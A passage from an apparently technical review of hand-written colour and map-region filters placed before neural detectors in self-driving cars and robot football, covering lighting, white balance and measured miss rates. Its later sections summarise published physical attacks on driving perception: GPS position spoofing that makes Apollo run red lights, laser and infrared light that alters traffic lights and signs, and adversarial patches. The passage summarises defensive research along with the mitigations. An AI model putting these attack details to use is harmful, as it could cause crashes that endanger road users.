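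US regulations, in eCFR's *Traffic Control Devices on Federal-Aid and Other Streets and Highways* (2026), limit each sign colour to a region of a standard chart that leaves out brightness. Each colour has one region for daylight and another for night, which assumes a standard light similar to a filament bulb. One corner of the night-time region for white, at (0.475, 0.452), lies inside the daytime region for yellow, so a rule built from the daytime regions would classify some legal white signs as yellow at night.

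Red shifts much less, and most of its night-time range lies inside its daytime range. This is good evidence in favour of colour rules for red signs, at least under these two lights. The small shift also fits the invented figures, in which the red sign has a saturation of 0.97 under the orange light.

Glare is a greater threat because red signs are dark, so the same amount of stray light dilutes their colour more. For several common types of sheeting, eCFR requires a daytime luminance factor (brightness relative to a perfect white surface) of at least 27 per cent for white, but only 2.5 to 12 per cent for red. Retroreflective sheeting, which sends headlight beams back towards the car, also dulls sign colours by day. In the Federal Highway Administration's *Daytime Color Appearance of Retroreflective Traffic Control Sign Materials* (2013), 17 observers judged six sign colours in daylight, and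 the material lowered the apparent saturation and brightness of all six.

### Known lights, several images and statistics

Knowing the colour of the light removes much of the ambiguity. Zickler and colleagues measure it with a calibration target, then rotate the colour axes so that one points along that colour. Glossy highlights have the colour of the light, so they disappear from the other two axes. This works in a factory, and on the road at night the light on retroreflective signs is also largely known, because most of the light they return comes from the car's own headlights.

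Partial knowledge of the light can also be enough for a fixed colour rule to work. *Removing Shadows from Color Images* (Lu, 2006) builds on a method that assumes matte surfaces, narrow-band sensors and lights whose colour depends only on temperature, like that of a glowing filament. As the temperature changes, the logarithms of a surface's colour ratios move along a straight line, whose direction is the same for every surface. Measuring only at right angles to that direction gives one number that doesn't depend on the light's temperature. However, two paints that differ only along the line become indistinguishable, and many LED and gas-discharge lamps don't fit the assumption about temperature.

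Ho and Kriegman note that the theorem does not extend to three or more images. Three images taken under three known lights generally determine which way the surface faces at every point. If the images show different objects, those directions usually don't fit together into a surface. A car collects many frames, but this result helps it little because its viewpoint changes from frame to frame while the sun hardly moves.

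A designer can also settle for a measure that light usually changes only a little. Chen and colleagues chose the direction in which brightness rises most steeply. They photographed 20 objects under 64 flashes each and measured how often this direction agreed between images of the same object. They then used the result to recognise 10 faces from a single frontally lit image of each. The method made no errors when the light was up to 50 degrees to the side. Between 50 and 77 degrees it was wrong 1.4 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for simple image correlation. The steepness of the rise, unlike its direction, varied greatly with the light, so fixed thresholds on edge strength have a similar weakness to fixed colour rules.

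### Correcting for the light

Software can estimate the colour of the light and divide it out before applying the rule. This correction is called colour constancy, or white balance in photography. If the software correctly estimates the orange light as (1.0, 0.5, 0.2), dividing the board's pixel by those values gives (0.8, 0.8, 0.8), and the rule rejects the board as it should.

Most cameras already correct for the colour of the light. *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?* (Afifi and Brown, 2019) describes how a camera's processor white-balances the raw image and then adjusts hue, saturation and contrast in further, non-linear steps. A colour rule that runs on ordinary camera output therefore depends on the camera's estimate of the light's colour.

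Researchers measure the error in an estimate of the light's colour as the angle between the estimated and true light, treated as arrows in red-green-blue space. If the true light is white, the estimate has to be about 15 degrees off before a corrected white board reaches a saturation of 0.5. A much smaller error can make the rule reject a faded sign. If the sign's paint has weathered to (0.6, 0.28, 0.28), it still passes in white light, with a saturation of 0.53. But the car might be in a brick street whose average colour is (0.42, 0.35, 0.33). A classic method called grey world assumes that the average of any scene is grey, so it treats the street's reddish tint as the colour of the light and divides it out. This lowers the sign's saturation to 0.44, and the rule rejects a sign it would have accepted without the correction. The estimate was only 6 degrees off, and an error of a little over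 2 degrees in the same direction would have been enough to cause the rejection.

Errors of this size are common. Lee and colleagues tested estimators on 1,271 images dominated by a single colour. Grey world was off by 6.8 degrees on average and by 14.1 degrees on the worst quarter of images. Their own method, a small neural network, reduced these errors to 1.9 and 4.7 degrees. On a standard set of more varied scenes, the best method they list was off by 1.35 degrees on average and by 3.2 on the worst quarter. The worst-quarter figure matters more for a safety limit. A good estimator should rarely make a white board look red, but its errors can still cause a fixed colour rule to miss a faded sign.

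The colour of the light is harder to estimate at night. *RL-AWB* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that sensor noise can swamp the signal and that several lamps of different colours may light the same scene, so a single estimate for the whole image can't be right everywhere. The paper also tests estimators on night-time images from cameras that the training data did not include. The errors of FC4, an established network, averaged 12 to 14 degrees overall and 19 to 24 degrees on the worst quarter of images, depending on which of two datasets it was trained on. Errors that large are enough to turn white into red. The paper's new method, which tunes a hand-designed estimator for each image, kept the average error near 3 degrees whichever dataset it was trained on, though it sometimes made a good initial estimate worse.

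Later processing does not remove these errors. *Illuminant-Adaptive 3D Lookup Tables for Camera Color Correction* (2026) simulated errors typical of FC4 and found that colours were less accurate than when the light was known, even with the best correction method. *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model* (2026) found that colour constancy declines in both people and a neural network when the cues around an object are removed. A rule that judges each pixel separately lacks those cues unless an earlier step uses them.

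Wrong white balance makes networks less accurate too. When Afifi and Brown simulated it on a large set of photographs, six older image classifiers lost 10 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. But they also found that training networks on images with realistic colour errors improved the results. A fixed threshold can't learn from such images, so an engineer can only change its value by hand.

### Whether an adapting filter is still fixed

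A grey-world step followed by a threshold is still a fixed pre-filter in the sense that it is written by hand and not trained on data. But the pixel values it accepts now depend on the rest of the image, so a red lorry in the next lane can change whether a sign passes. An attacker who controls a lamp or a large coloured surface could exploit this dependence.

Lee and colleagues' learned estimator for single-colour scenes is a network with about 61,500 trained parameters, which is tiny by current standards but far more than a reviewer can read. Containment still holds for the corrected pixels, but a reviewer can no longer tell from the threshold alone which parts of the original image the filter excludes. Part of the filter is also now a trained model of the kind it was supposed to limit.

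Locking the camera's white balance makes the accepted values fixed again, but brings back the original problem with coloured light. A compromise is to cap the correction, for example by letting the software change the ratio between any two channels by a factor of at most 1.25. A saturation of 0.5 means that the largest channel is twice the smallest. A patch whose red value is less than 1.6 times its smallest channel can therefore never pass, whatever the estimator does, and one whose red value is at least 2.5 times its smallest channel always passes the saturation test. A reviewer can check both limits by hand. The cap also limits how much the correction can help. Under the orange light in the table, the white board's red value is five times its blue value. The largest permitted correction reduces that ratio only to four, so the board still has a saturation of 0.75.

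## Measured misses of colour and region filters in ordinary conditions

Optics explains why a colour rule can reject a real sign, but measuring how often it does requires tests on real images. Ideally, a test would report recall for both the filter and the system on the same images, but few researchers have done this. Most wanted to know whether a rule made the whole system faster or more accurate, so readers must work out the rule's own misses from other figures.

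Most of the tests are also old, dating from 2010 to 2019, and pair hand-written rules with detectors far weaker than today's. They are still useful evidence about the rules, since a colour threshold from 2010 would accept and reject the same pixels now.

### Road signs with the colour rule swapped

*Goal Evaluation of Segmentation Algorithms for Traffic Sign Recognition* (Gómez-Moreno, Maldonado-Bascón and colleagues, 2010) compared colour rules in a system for cataloguing Spanish road signs. Each rule marked the pixels that might belong to a sign. A shape test then kept triangles, circles, rectangles and semicircles, and a support vector machine, a type of trained classifier that predates deep learning, identified the sign. Only the colour rule changed, so any difference in the results came from it.

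The team chose the 313 test images from thousands of frames to be difficult, with low light, rain, hidden signs or backgrounds of a similar colour. The best rule led to correct recognition in 69.49 per cent of the cases where it was possible, and in 78.29 per cent on a second set from other cameras and places. Normalised colour did best overall on both sets.

Since system recall cannot exceed filter recall, the best rule must have passed at least 69.49 per cent of the cases in the first set. It may have passed nearly all of them, in which case the shape test or the classifier caused most of the misses. The scores cover only the whole system, and Gómez-Moreno and colleagues warn that they are for comparing methods and are not absolute.

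The team also varied the thresholds one at a time. For normalised colour, one threshold sets how similar the three channels must be for a pixel to count as grey. At 0.17, the system missed three signs in every frame and made no false recognitions. At 0.13, it recognised signs more often in total, but it missed a fourth sign in every frame and made some false recognitions. For a car, the number of signs missed entirely matters more than the score per frame, and the setting with the best score per frame did not miss the fewest signs.

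Fixed thresholds did have one clear success. The team had trained a support vector machine to classify pixel colours, and it lost fewer signs than any hand-set rule on the first set but did poorly on the second, mainly because it misjudged white. The hand-set thresholds held up on the second set. A learned filter can evidently transfer worse to new cameras than a simple rule, at least when trained on little data. Edge-based rules, which ignore colour, gave too many false recognitions to use alone but worked best on a purely white sign that marks the end of a prohibition. The paper concludes that "No method performs well in all the contexts."

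The final run, 7,799 images over 12 kilometres of town and country road, was the closest to an ordinary drive. The thresholds that corrected for brightness lost one sign or none, and a plain hue-and-saturation rule lost three. But the team counted losses against whichever method had found the most signs, so a sign that every method missed is not counted as a loss.

### Road signs with and without a colour rule

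In *Fast Traffic Sign Recognition Using Color Segmentation and Deep Convolutional Networks*, Youssef, Albani and colleagues made a more direct comparison by running the same detector with and without a colour rule. The rule drops a pixel if green is its largest channel, or if its red and blue values are both close to its green. This removes most vegetation, road and sky. A trained detector based on edge directions searches what is left, and a neural network then identifies each sign. The tests used 300 German images and 471 Italian ones, and the Italian collection includes scenes at night and in fog.

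| Sign group | Score without rule | Score with rule |
|---|---|---|
| German, prohibition | 96.33 | 98.67 |
| German, danger | 96.12 | 96.01 |
| German, mandatory | 89.18 | 90.43 |
| Italian, prohibition | 96.63 | 97.87 |
| Italian, danger | 98.00 | 98.12 |
| Italian, information | 81.06 | 89.71 |

The score is the area under a curve, in per cent, that summarises the detector's performance across all settings of its own threshold. The rule discarded 69 per cent of the pixels in the German images and 82 per cent in the Italian ones, and cut processing time to about a third. Accuracy rose in five of the six groups, with the largest gain for square information signs, which the detector easily confuses with windows and other square objects in towns.

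This is the best evidence that a colour rule can help a learned detector, but the rule may still discard some signs. The score combines misses with false alarms, so a rule that loses a few signs can still raise it by removing enough false alarms. Youssef and colleagues report, without giving figures, that fog slightly increased the misses and that the colour rule was less accurate at night, when street lamps tint the scene and headlights blur it.

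Their rule also changes how far a pixel must differ from grey, depending on whether the software classifies the scene as daylight, night or fog. It classifies the scene by the spread of brightness in the image. At night, a pixel stays only if its red and green values differ by at least 40 on a scale of 255, or its green and blue values by at least 25. In fog, a difference of 5 in either pair is enough. A faded red sign with red, green and blue values of (180, 120, 100) passes at both settings. In half the light, its values are (90, 60, 50), with differences of 30 and 10, so the filter keeps the sign if the software has classified the scene as fog but removes it if the software has classified the scene as night.

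*Evaluation of algorithms for traffic sign detection* (Lopez-Montiel, Rubio and colleagues, 2019) compared a colour threshold and shape test with the neural network Faster R-CNN on US road images. The colour and shape method found 38 per cent of prohibition signs and 16 per cent of warning signs, while Faster R-CNN found 93 and 98 per cent.

These figures are recalls for a complete detector, made up of the colour threshold and the shape test, rather than for a filter alone. The detector could report only one sign per image, but this explains little of the gap. The collection has 3,232 signs in 2,857 images, so finding one sign in every image would still give a recall of about 88 per cent. More importantly, a detector working alone has to reject doubtful patches that a pre-filter could pass to the network, so the same colour threshold would probably lose fewer signs as a pre-filter.

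*Real-time vehicle detection using low-cost sensors* (Kourantidis, 2019) reports a similar result for cars. Hand-designed candidates followed by a support vector machine never produced a working detector, but a network trained on whole images reached an average precision of 85.87 per cent on motorways, in towns and on rural roads. The two designs differed in both candidates and classifier, so the result doesn't show which part of the older one failed.

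### Robot football

RoboCup, an international robotics competition, has in effect been a long public test of colour rules, because its organisers gradually removed the conditions that made them work. In its Standard Platform League, every team used the same small humanoid robot, the NAO, which has little computing power. *Machine Learning for Realistic Ball Detection in RoboCup SPL* (Bloisi, Del Duchetto and colleagues, 2017) explains that most teams relied on colour segmentation, helped by a red ball, yellow goals and controlled lighting. The league then moved to white goals, a black-and-white ball (in 2016) and natural light. *ROBO* (2019) describes the same gradual change from objects a robot can recognise by colour to objects like those in human football.

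At first, many teams kept a hand-written rule to propose candidates and added a small network to check them. One rule scanned the image along vertical lines and grouped everything that was not green into boxes that might contain a robot. According to *Using Convolutional Neural Networks in Robots with Limited Computational Resources* (2017), it ran in under two milliseconds and worked very well in simulation, but produced false detections when the colour calibration was wrong or the light was difficult.

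False candidates are the less serious problem, since the network can reject them. Leiva, Cruz and colleagues (2018) report in *Playing Soccer without Colors in the SPL* that the hand-written colour rule in their earlier system could also produce no candidates at all in bad conditions. They describe that system's network as very robust to lighting changes, so the rule was the weak part.

Their solution was another hand-written rule, based on contrast instead of colour. It works on grey images, keeps small windows with strong contrast along with the windows next to them, and then looks for blobs of the size a ball would have at that position. It passes about ten ball candidates per frame to two small networks. To detect robots, it looks for changes in brightness that could mark their feet. Leiva and colleagues tested the system on about 600 frames in several kinds of lighting and, unusually,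 measured both stages. The last two rows of the table follow from the first two.

| | Ball | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Filter recall | 99.3% | 97.2% |
| System recall | 97.1% | 94.9% |
| Misses per 1,000 caused by the filter | 7 | 28 |
| Misses per 1,000 caused by the networks | 22 | 23 |

A well-designed fixed rule can therefore pass almost everything in varied light, but the rule for robots still caused more than half of the system's misses. In the same test, the ball detector of B-Human, a leading team from Bremen, scored only 69.7 per cent. The comparison may have put B-Human's software at a disadvantage, because Leiva and colleagues ran it on their own field and in lighting they chose.

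Their networks also performed badly at first because the team had trained them on public image collections, whose patches looked different from the ones the new rule produced. The team had to collect patches from the rule itself and retrain. A network's recall therefore depends on the filter in front of it, and an engineer who changes the filter has to measure both again.

By 2026, B-Human had dropped the ball rule. Its league had merged with another, and the team had moved to a larger robot. *B-Human '26* (Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues, 2026) describes a single network that finds balls and robots 60 times a second. Hasselbring and colleagues attribute the change to the new appearance of the ball and the players, not to lighting. For the field lines, the team kept the older combination of hand-written steps and a classifier for small patches. B-Human won every football competition it entered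 that year, but *B-Human '26* gives no recall figures.

Fixed rules now also run after the network. In *A Hierarchical, Model-Based System for High-Performance Humanoid Soccer* (2025), a network proposes the ball, and the software then calculates the ball's height above the ground to remove false detections. This check would also reject a real ball kicked above the height limit, but the network would at least have processed the whole scene first.

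### Region proposals in everyday photographs

The largest recall studies concern region proposals, the boxes that R-CNN searched. Recall depends on how closely a box must fit the object. Fit is usually measured by overlap, the area that the proposed and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box of the right size shifted sideways by a third of its width has an overlap of 0.5, the traditional threshold for a match.

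*How good are detection proposals, really?* (2014) reports that EdgeBoxes, one of the best methods, reached about 93 per cent recall at this pass mark with 1,000 boxes per image, leaving about seven objects in 100 without an adequate box. EdgeBoxes has no trained parameters of its own but relies on a trained edge detector. The hand-designed Selective Search also ranked among the best.

Hosang and colleagues measured how such misses affect a detector's accuracy. They took an older detector that searches the whole image and ran it on about 5,000 photographs of 20 kinds of object. They then discarded every detection that did not closely match one of 1,000 proposals. The average score (mean average precision) fell from 34.4 to 33.0 with the best proposal method and to 32.3 with Selective Search.

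The average loss was small, but the effect varied widely between objects. With Selective Search, the score fell from 39.1 to 33.1 for people, from 57.2 to 49.4 for cars and from 26.7 to 15.6 for bottles. It rose from 22.4 to 26.3 for cats and from 25.1 to 30.5 for tables. The average therefore doesn't show that the filter harmed detection of people and cars, the two kinds of object that matter most on a road. Part of the loss came from boxes that fitted badly and lowered the detector's confidence in real objects.

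Hosang and colleagues also tested boxes chosen without looking at the image. They drew the positions and sizes at random from the statistics of objects in the training images, which resembles a fixed rule about where objects usually appear. The average score fell to 28.0 and the score for cars to 41.2. These results overstate the risk of a fixed or map-based region, which covers a wide area and does not have to fit each object, but they show how far scores can fall under such a rule when objects appear in unusual places.

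Another test used Fast R-CNN, a neural detector that depends on proposals. When the team added a perfect box for every real object to the proposals, the average score rose from 67.8 to 71.2. The score for people rose from 68.3 to 76.8, and the score for cars from 78.1 to 84.3. The network could recognise many of these objects but had not received good enough boxes for them.

Brightness also affected the proposals. Hosang and colleagues varied the brightness of each photograph between 50 and 150 per cent of the original. Methods that start by grouping similar pixels, such as Selective Search, produced noticeably different boxes even after slight changes. This test measured how much the boxes changed, not how many objects they missed, because the new boxes may still have covered the objects.

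### What learned detectors lose

Learned detectors that run without a filter also miss signs. In the US road-sign test by Lopez-Montiel and colleagues, Faster R-CNN missed 7 per cent of prohibition signs, 2 per cent of warning signs and 16 per cent of mandatory signs, the group that includes speed limits. A faster network, SSD, missed 11, 4 and 23 per cent of the same groups. The images vary in lighting, but the results are not split by time of day.

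Changes in light also hurt networks, as Afifi and Brown's white-balance test showed. Lin, Affinita and colleagues (2025) write in *Self-supervised Feature Extraction for Enhanced Ball Detection on Soccer Robots* that changes in illumination are still a problem in outdoor football and that strong, long shadows can confuse the robots. They trained a small network on images from outdoor matches, aiming to let it adapt to a new field or new lighting from a few labelled examples.

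A filter adds its own misses to the network's, except where the network would have missed the same objects anyway. To measure how many it adds, a team would have to run a current detector with and without the filter on the same images and report recall separately for day, night and glare. Youssef and colleagues came closest to this, but they used an older detector and a score that pools all conditions. The recent football papers by Lin and colleagues and by Hasselbring and colleagues contain no such comparison. The claim that colour rules degrade more than networks when the light changes therefore rests mainly on the experience of Leiva and colleagues and on the physics of colour. The claim is plausible, but the size of the difference for current detectors is uncertain.

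### How accuracy figures leave out filter misses

A published recall can be correct and still not count the objects that the filter removed. *Efficient Single Object Detection on Image Patches* (Moos, 2023) describes a small network that recognises the ball for a NAO robot. A hand-written step scans each camera image and passes on about 30 patches that might contain the ball. The training and test data consist of 225,350 such patches from real games, labelled by hand. On the test patches, the network made no false detections and found 86.66 per cent of the balls in those patches.

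Any ball the scan overlooked produced no patch, so it is missing from the data. If the scan had passed 95 per cent of balls (an invented figure), the robot would have found about 82 per cent of all balls. The test results give no way to estimate the scan's real pass rate.

Moos also added a quick check inside the network that rejects obvious background early. It stopped 43 per cent of the test patches, and the number of balls found fell from 25,134 to 25,033. This check is also a filter. Because it ran on the labelled patches, the results include the 101 balls it lost, but not the balls lost by the hand-written scan.

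Moos deliberately accepts modest recall, reasoning that a robot does better to lose the ball for a few frames than to chase a false one. That is sensible in football, where missing the ball usually loses only a moment's play. In a car, a miss is usually the more dangerous error, so a designer who copied the same settings would be guarding against the wrong one, probably without noticing.

The Rome pipeline has a similar gap. Youssef and colleagues report that their network assigned 93 per cent of 347 detected signs to a class, but the 347 exclude any signs that the colour rule or the detector missed. They also give the detection stage an "overall accuracy" of 95.23 per cent, which equals the average of the three Italian scores in the table above. That average is not the share of signs the system found, so multiplying it by 93 per cent would not give the whole pipeline's recall.

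Even within the patches, accuracy can hide missed balls. Lin and colleagues report 96 per cent accuracy, which includes correct decisions that a patch contains no ball. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall and ignores those decisions, is 0.904. Recall would be 0.904 / (2 − 0.904), or 82 per cent, if all the errors were misses, and 100 per cent if all were false alarms. The reported accuracy is therefore compatible with missing almost one ball in five, not counting any that never became patches.

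To avoid these gaps, a tester has to label every relevant object in the original images, not only in the patches. Recording which objects passed the filter then takes little extra work.

### What a benchmark can establish

A test of this kind can give a good estimate of typical filter recall for one camera in the conditions it covers, and the estimate is more precise when the test includes more objects. If each of the 600 frames in Leiva and colleagues' test showed a ball, their rule missed about four. That result is consistent with a true miss rate of about 0.2 to 1.7 per cent, and the range is wider if many frames come from the same scene. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a rule misses fewer than one sign in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent signs with no misses.

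Misses in rare conditions are harder to measure. Suppose drivers see 1 per cent of signs in low sun, and the rule rejects half of those. Its overall recall could still be 99.5 per cent, even though its recall in low sun is 50 per cent. A random sample of 300 signs would contain about three in low sun, and one sample in 20 would contain none.

Gómez-Moreno and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing difficult frames. Such frames are good for finding failures but cannot show how common those failures are on the road. An engineer needs the miss rate in each condition, measured on a selected set, and the frequency of each condition, measured in ordinary driving. The overall miss rate is the sum, over all conditions, of frequency times miss rate. This sum leaves out any signs the rule would miss in conditions that nobody thought to include.

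Results may not carry over to new places and equipment either. Youssef and colleagues set separate thresholds for the German and Italian images because the cameras rendered the sky and the colour red differently. Their scores are for a rule already fitted to the camera, so a car maker that changed the camera, or sold the car in a country with different signs and street lamps, would have to refit the rule and measure its misses again.

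## What attack experiments show

An attacker can deliberately create conditions that rarely arise on their own. A filter that misses one light in 1,000 on ordinary drives may miss every light at a junction where someone has falsified the car's position or tampered with the colours its camera records. Average recall is therefore a poor measure of security. Containment holds up better, and few of the attacks researchers have tried break it. Most make the system miss a real object or misread one that the filter correctly accepted.

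### Moving the region

Apollo's traffic-light detector searches only a rectangle around the point where the map and the car's estimated position place the light. In *Fooling Perception via Location*, Tang, Shen and Chen (2021) tested what happens when the car's estimated position is false. They ran Apollo 5.0, now an old version, in a driving simulator on a two-lane road with several junctions. The light at the first junction was red and the one at the next was green. Without interference, the car always stopped at the red light.

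The attack shifts the car's estimated position sideways as the car approaches the junction. An attacker can do this because civilian GPS signals carry no proof of origin, so a receiver can mistake a false signal for a real one. Tang and colleagues altered the position data inside the software instead of transmitting a false signal. The software then projected the mapped traffic light from the wrong viewpoint, which placed the search region to one side of the real light.

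| Sideways error | What the region contained | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m or less | The red light | Stopped |
| 3 to 4.5 m | Only the green light at the next junction | Ran the red light in at least four of five runs |
| More than 4.5 m | No light | Stopped |

At exactly 3 metres, the car ran the red light in all five runs. Five out of five is consistent with a true success rate as low as 55 per cent, and every run used the same road. The false position also had to arrive before the car was already set to stop. If it arrived too early, though, the car steered to correct an error that did not exist and could leave the road before the junction.

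The car ran the red light because Apollo treated the light it found in the region as the mapped one. The network had correctly detected a green light, and containment held because that light was inside the region the software had computed. When Apollo finds several lights in the region, it picks the one nearest to the projected position, but when it finds only one, it uses that light even if it belongs to another junction.

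An empty region led to a safer result because it contradicted the map. The map showed a light ahead, the detector reported "unknown", and the planning software stopped the car. The distant green light didn't contradict the map, because the map showed one light and the detector found one. A map can't record which colour a light should be showing at a given moment.

An attacker can also exploit this caution, since an error of 5 metres made the car stop at a green light in every run. An unexpected stop can cause a rear-end collision, but it is usually less dangerous than driving into crossing traffic.

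A second hand-written check, which Tang and colleagues did not test, might have caught the wrong light. The software could compare the light's size in the image with the size expected at its mapped distance, since a light three times as far away looks a third as tall. A sideways error barely changes that distance, so the expected size would barely change either.

Widening the region would tolerate larger position errors, but it is a less promising remedy because it would also take in more lights from other lanes and junctions. With a narrow region, such as Possatti and colleagues' projected sphere of radius 1.5 metres, a sideways error larger than roughly the radius would exclude the real light.

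### Positioning from several sensors

Tang and colleagues assumed that the attacker fully controls the car's estimated position, which is realistic only for a car that relies on GPS alone. Most highly automated cars combine GPS with lidar and other sensors, so a false GPS signal alone can't set the position.

Fusion is not a complete defence, however. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, 2020) describes an attack called FusionRipper, which begins with a small false offset, waits until the fused estimate starts to follow the false signal, and then quickly increases the error. Shen tested it on sensor recordings from six real drives. In every recording, its success rate was at least 97 per cent for errors that would take the car off the road and at least 91.3 per cent for errors that would put it on the wrong side. When Shen chose the attack's settings in advance, the average success rate was still above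 80 per cent.

According to Tang and colleagues, FusionRipper produced position errors of up to 10 metres, well above the 3 metres that moved the traffic-light region. They left combining the two attacks to future work, and doing so would probably be harder than the separate results suggest. FusionRipper has to wait for a vulnerable moment, which may not come in front of a red light. The error then grows fast, but the traffic-light attack worked only when the error was within a range about 1.5 metres wide. If the error went past that range, the car would stop.

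An attacker who can force a car off the road by falsifying its position can do serious harm without exploiting the traffic-light filter. The underlying weakness is in the positioning, although the filter adds one more way for a false position to cause a crash.

Later work proposes using lane markings as a defence. In *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) compare the car's sideways position as seen by the camera with its position from map matching. If the comparison reveals an attack, the software switches to a corrected estimate from several sources. They tested this in a simulator and on a public dataset. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) also proposes lane detection as a defence against FusionRipper. Since 3 metres is roughly the width of a lane, such a check has to identify which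 lane the car is in as well as its position within that lane.

Another option is to replace the stored map with one that a network draws from the car's cameras during the drive. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* that such networks tend to draw both sides of a road alike. They tested two networks on 100 scenes with uneven layouts, such as forks. Even without an attack, one network drew 60 of the scenes as symmetrical and the other about a third. Interference from the roadside made up to 44 per cent of the targeted routes unreachable on the resulting map. They did not study detection regions, but a region taken from such a map would contain the same errors. It would also no longer be a fixed filter, because a trained model would draw its boundary.

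### Changing the colour of a traffic light

In *Rolling Colors* (2022), Yan, Xu and colleagues shone a laser into the camera to change the apparent colour of the traffic light, leaving the region unchanged. Most car cameras record an image one row at a time, so a brief flash affects only the rows being recorded at that moment and leaves a coloured stripe across part of the picture. A green stripe over a red light can cause the network to classify the light as green.

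The team tested five cameras with two recognition systems, Apollo's and an open-source model written for a competition. They then tried the attack on a moving car while a person at the roadside aimed by hand.

| | Red read as green | Green read as red |
|---|---|---|
| Most vulnerable camera, stationary | 30% | 86.25% |
| All cameras and systems, stationary | 20.53% | 44.95% |
| Moving car | 42.1% (16 of 38 trials) | 18% (9 of 50 trials) |

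Making a green light look red was easier in the stationary tests and harder in the moving ones. The two kinds of test also measure success differently, since a trial on a moving car covers many frames. So none of these percentages is a good estimate of how often the attack would work in traffic. The moving tests show that it can work from outside the car at speeds of up to about 20 kilometres per hour.

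Many failed attacks made the detector lose the light altogether, including 34.59 per cent of attacks on red lights in the stationary tests. A car with a map should respond by stopping, as Apollo did when its region was empty, but the dangerous result is again a plausible wrong answer. When Yan and colleagues replayed their most successful attacks in a simulator, Apollo began to brake or move within half a second of the apparent colour change. In some cases the car ran a red light and hit other traffic, or stopped in the middle of the junction.

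A map region gives no protection against this attack. The filter selected the right part of the image, but the stripe changed the colours inside it. Yan and colleagues had no map for Apollo to use, so they supplied the region by hand.

The experiments did not test a hand-written colour rule, but the earlier lighting arithmetic suggests how one would behave. Laser light adds to what the camera already receives. If a red lamp is stored as (1.0, 0.2, 0.1) and the laser stripe adds 0.8 to the green channel, the result is (1.0, 1.0, 0.1), which is yellow. Added green light can't lower the red value, and green can't rise above 1, so the lamp's own pixels never become greener than yellow unless the camera changes its exposure or white balance.

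The dark housing around the lamp has no such protection. A pixel of (0.05, 0.05, 0.05) becomes (0.05, 0.85, 0.05), a strong green. A rule that selects green pixels would accept it, though a shape test might then reject a long stripe of them. A rule that selects red pixels could miss the lamp entirely.

Yan and colleagues propose two possible changes to the camera. The first is to record its rows in random order, which would scatter a flash over the whole image instead of forming a stripe. A simulation showed this effect. The second is to start each frame at a random row, so that the stripe would jump between frames and could rarely mislead the car for long. Either change would require new camera hardware but no retraining of the network.

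### Infrared light on road signs

Camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which people can't see. Ordinary cameras have an optical filter that blocks it, but some car cameras are built without the filter to improve night vision. In images from those cameras, infrared light falling on a sign appears as a purple or magenta patch that a driver wouldn't see.

In *Invisible Reflections*, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) used reflected infrared laser light to make networks misread stop signs and speed limit signs. With the camera in a car moving at up to 13 kilometres per hour, the networks misread the sign in at least 80.5 per cent of frames. These networks only named signs that an earlier stage had located and cropped. Some detectors that locate and name a sign in one step resisted the attack better. One of them misread the stop sign at only one of four tested distances, where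 the researchers had tuned the attack.

Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, chose in advance which wrong answer a detector would give, for example making it read a speed limit of 100 as 30. They also made detectors miss signs completely. Across five kinds of attack on a car moving at 10 or 30 kilometres per hour, between 79.8 and 99.4 per cent of frames gave the intended result.

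In *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues demonstrated an infrared pattern that an attacker can switch on and off remotely. They drove past a speed-limit sign five times and ran seven networks on the video. The share of misread frames ranged from 23 to 98 per cent, depending on the network and the run.

A colour rule placed before these networks might let a moderate infrared patch through. The earlier rule for red signs accepts hues within 25 degrees of red and saturations of at least 0.5. If infrared light adds (0.3, 0.1, 0.3) to a sign pixel of (0.6, 0.1, 0.1), the result is (0.9, 0.2, 0.4). This pixel has a hue 17 degrees from red and a saturation of 0.78, so it passes, and the network receives the altered sign. A much brighter patch would fail the rule and leave a hole in the sign, which could cause the network to miss the sign instead of misreading it.

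Kühr and colleagues tested a different fixed filter, one that blocks infrared light. They photographed the same infrared pattern with and without the filter on one type of camera. Two networks misread every image taken without the filter and correctly read every image taken with it, at an average confidence of about 93 per cent. The filter was not trained on data, and it works regardless of which network comes after it.

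The infrared filter succeeds because the colours and shapes that identify a sign lie in visible light, so removing infrared loses little useful information in daylight. A saturation threshold, by contrast, can reject the sign itself. Kühr and colleagues warn that the infrared filter may reduce image quality in low light, and Zimmer and colleagues add that it can make lane markings harder to detect. Fitting one therefore reduces the risk of attack but may increase ordinary misses at night.

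The infrared filter also does not stop attacks that use visible light. Kühr and colleagues built a visible-light version of their device. In some colours, it made the network misread the stop sign in every frame at all four distances tested, from 5 to 20 metres. This version is less stealthy because people can see it.

### Patches inside the accepted region

An attacker can also change what is next to a traffic light without altering the light or the car's position. In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) printed patterns to go directly under a traffic light. Using full knowledge of a network, they designed the patterns to make it report a red light as green while still locating the light correctly in the image.

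A region filter would accept a report that gets only a light's colour wrong, and containment would still hold, because the light is real and in its mapped place.

Pavlitska and colleagues tested the patches on a research car that was driving itself on a closed site in Karlsruhe. Its software compared detections with a map and with earlier frames before deciding which signal applied. The effect of these checks depended on the type of error:

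| What the patch did to the network | What the whole system did |
|---|---|
| Invented a light that was not there | Filtered it out |
| Hid the real light | Reported "unknown" |
| Changed red to green at a junction with several lights | Used the unaffected light |
| Changed red to green at a junction with one light | Sometimes accepted green |

The first row is a success for fixed map rules, because without the map an invented green light might have sent the car into the junction. In the third row, a second light that the attacker had not altered protected the car, and the map helped by identifying which lights applied to the car.

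At a junction with one light, the patch only slightly reduced the network's confidence under a bright, clear sky, but under cloud it sometimes made the network read red as green. When this happened at a medium distance, the car kept its speed as it approached the red light. Closer in, the reading sometimes flickered between red and green, and the car alternated between holding its speed and braking hard. Within 2 metres the software always identified the correct colour, but by then the car could stop only beyond the stop line, inside the junction.

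The paper gives no success rate for these drives, so they show that the attack is possible but not how likely it is. They also show why late recovery may not be enough. A system that reads the light correctly for only the last 2 metres gets some credit when correct frames are counted, although by then the car can no longer stop safely.

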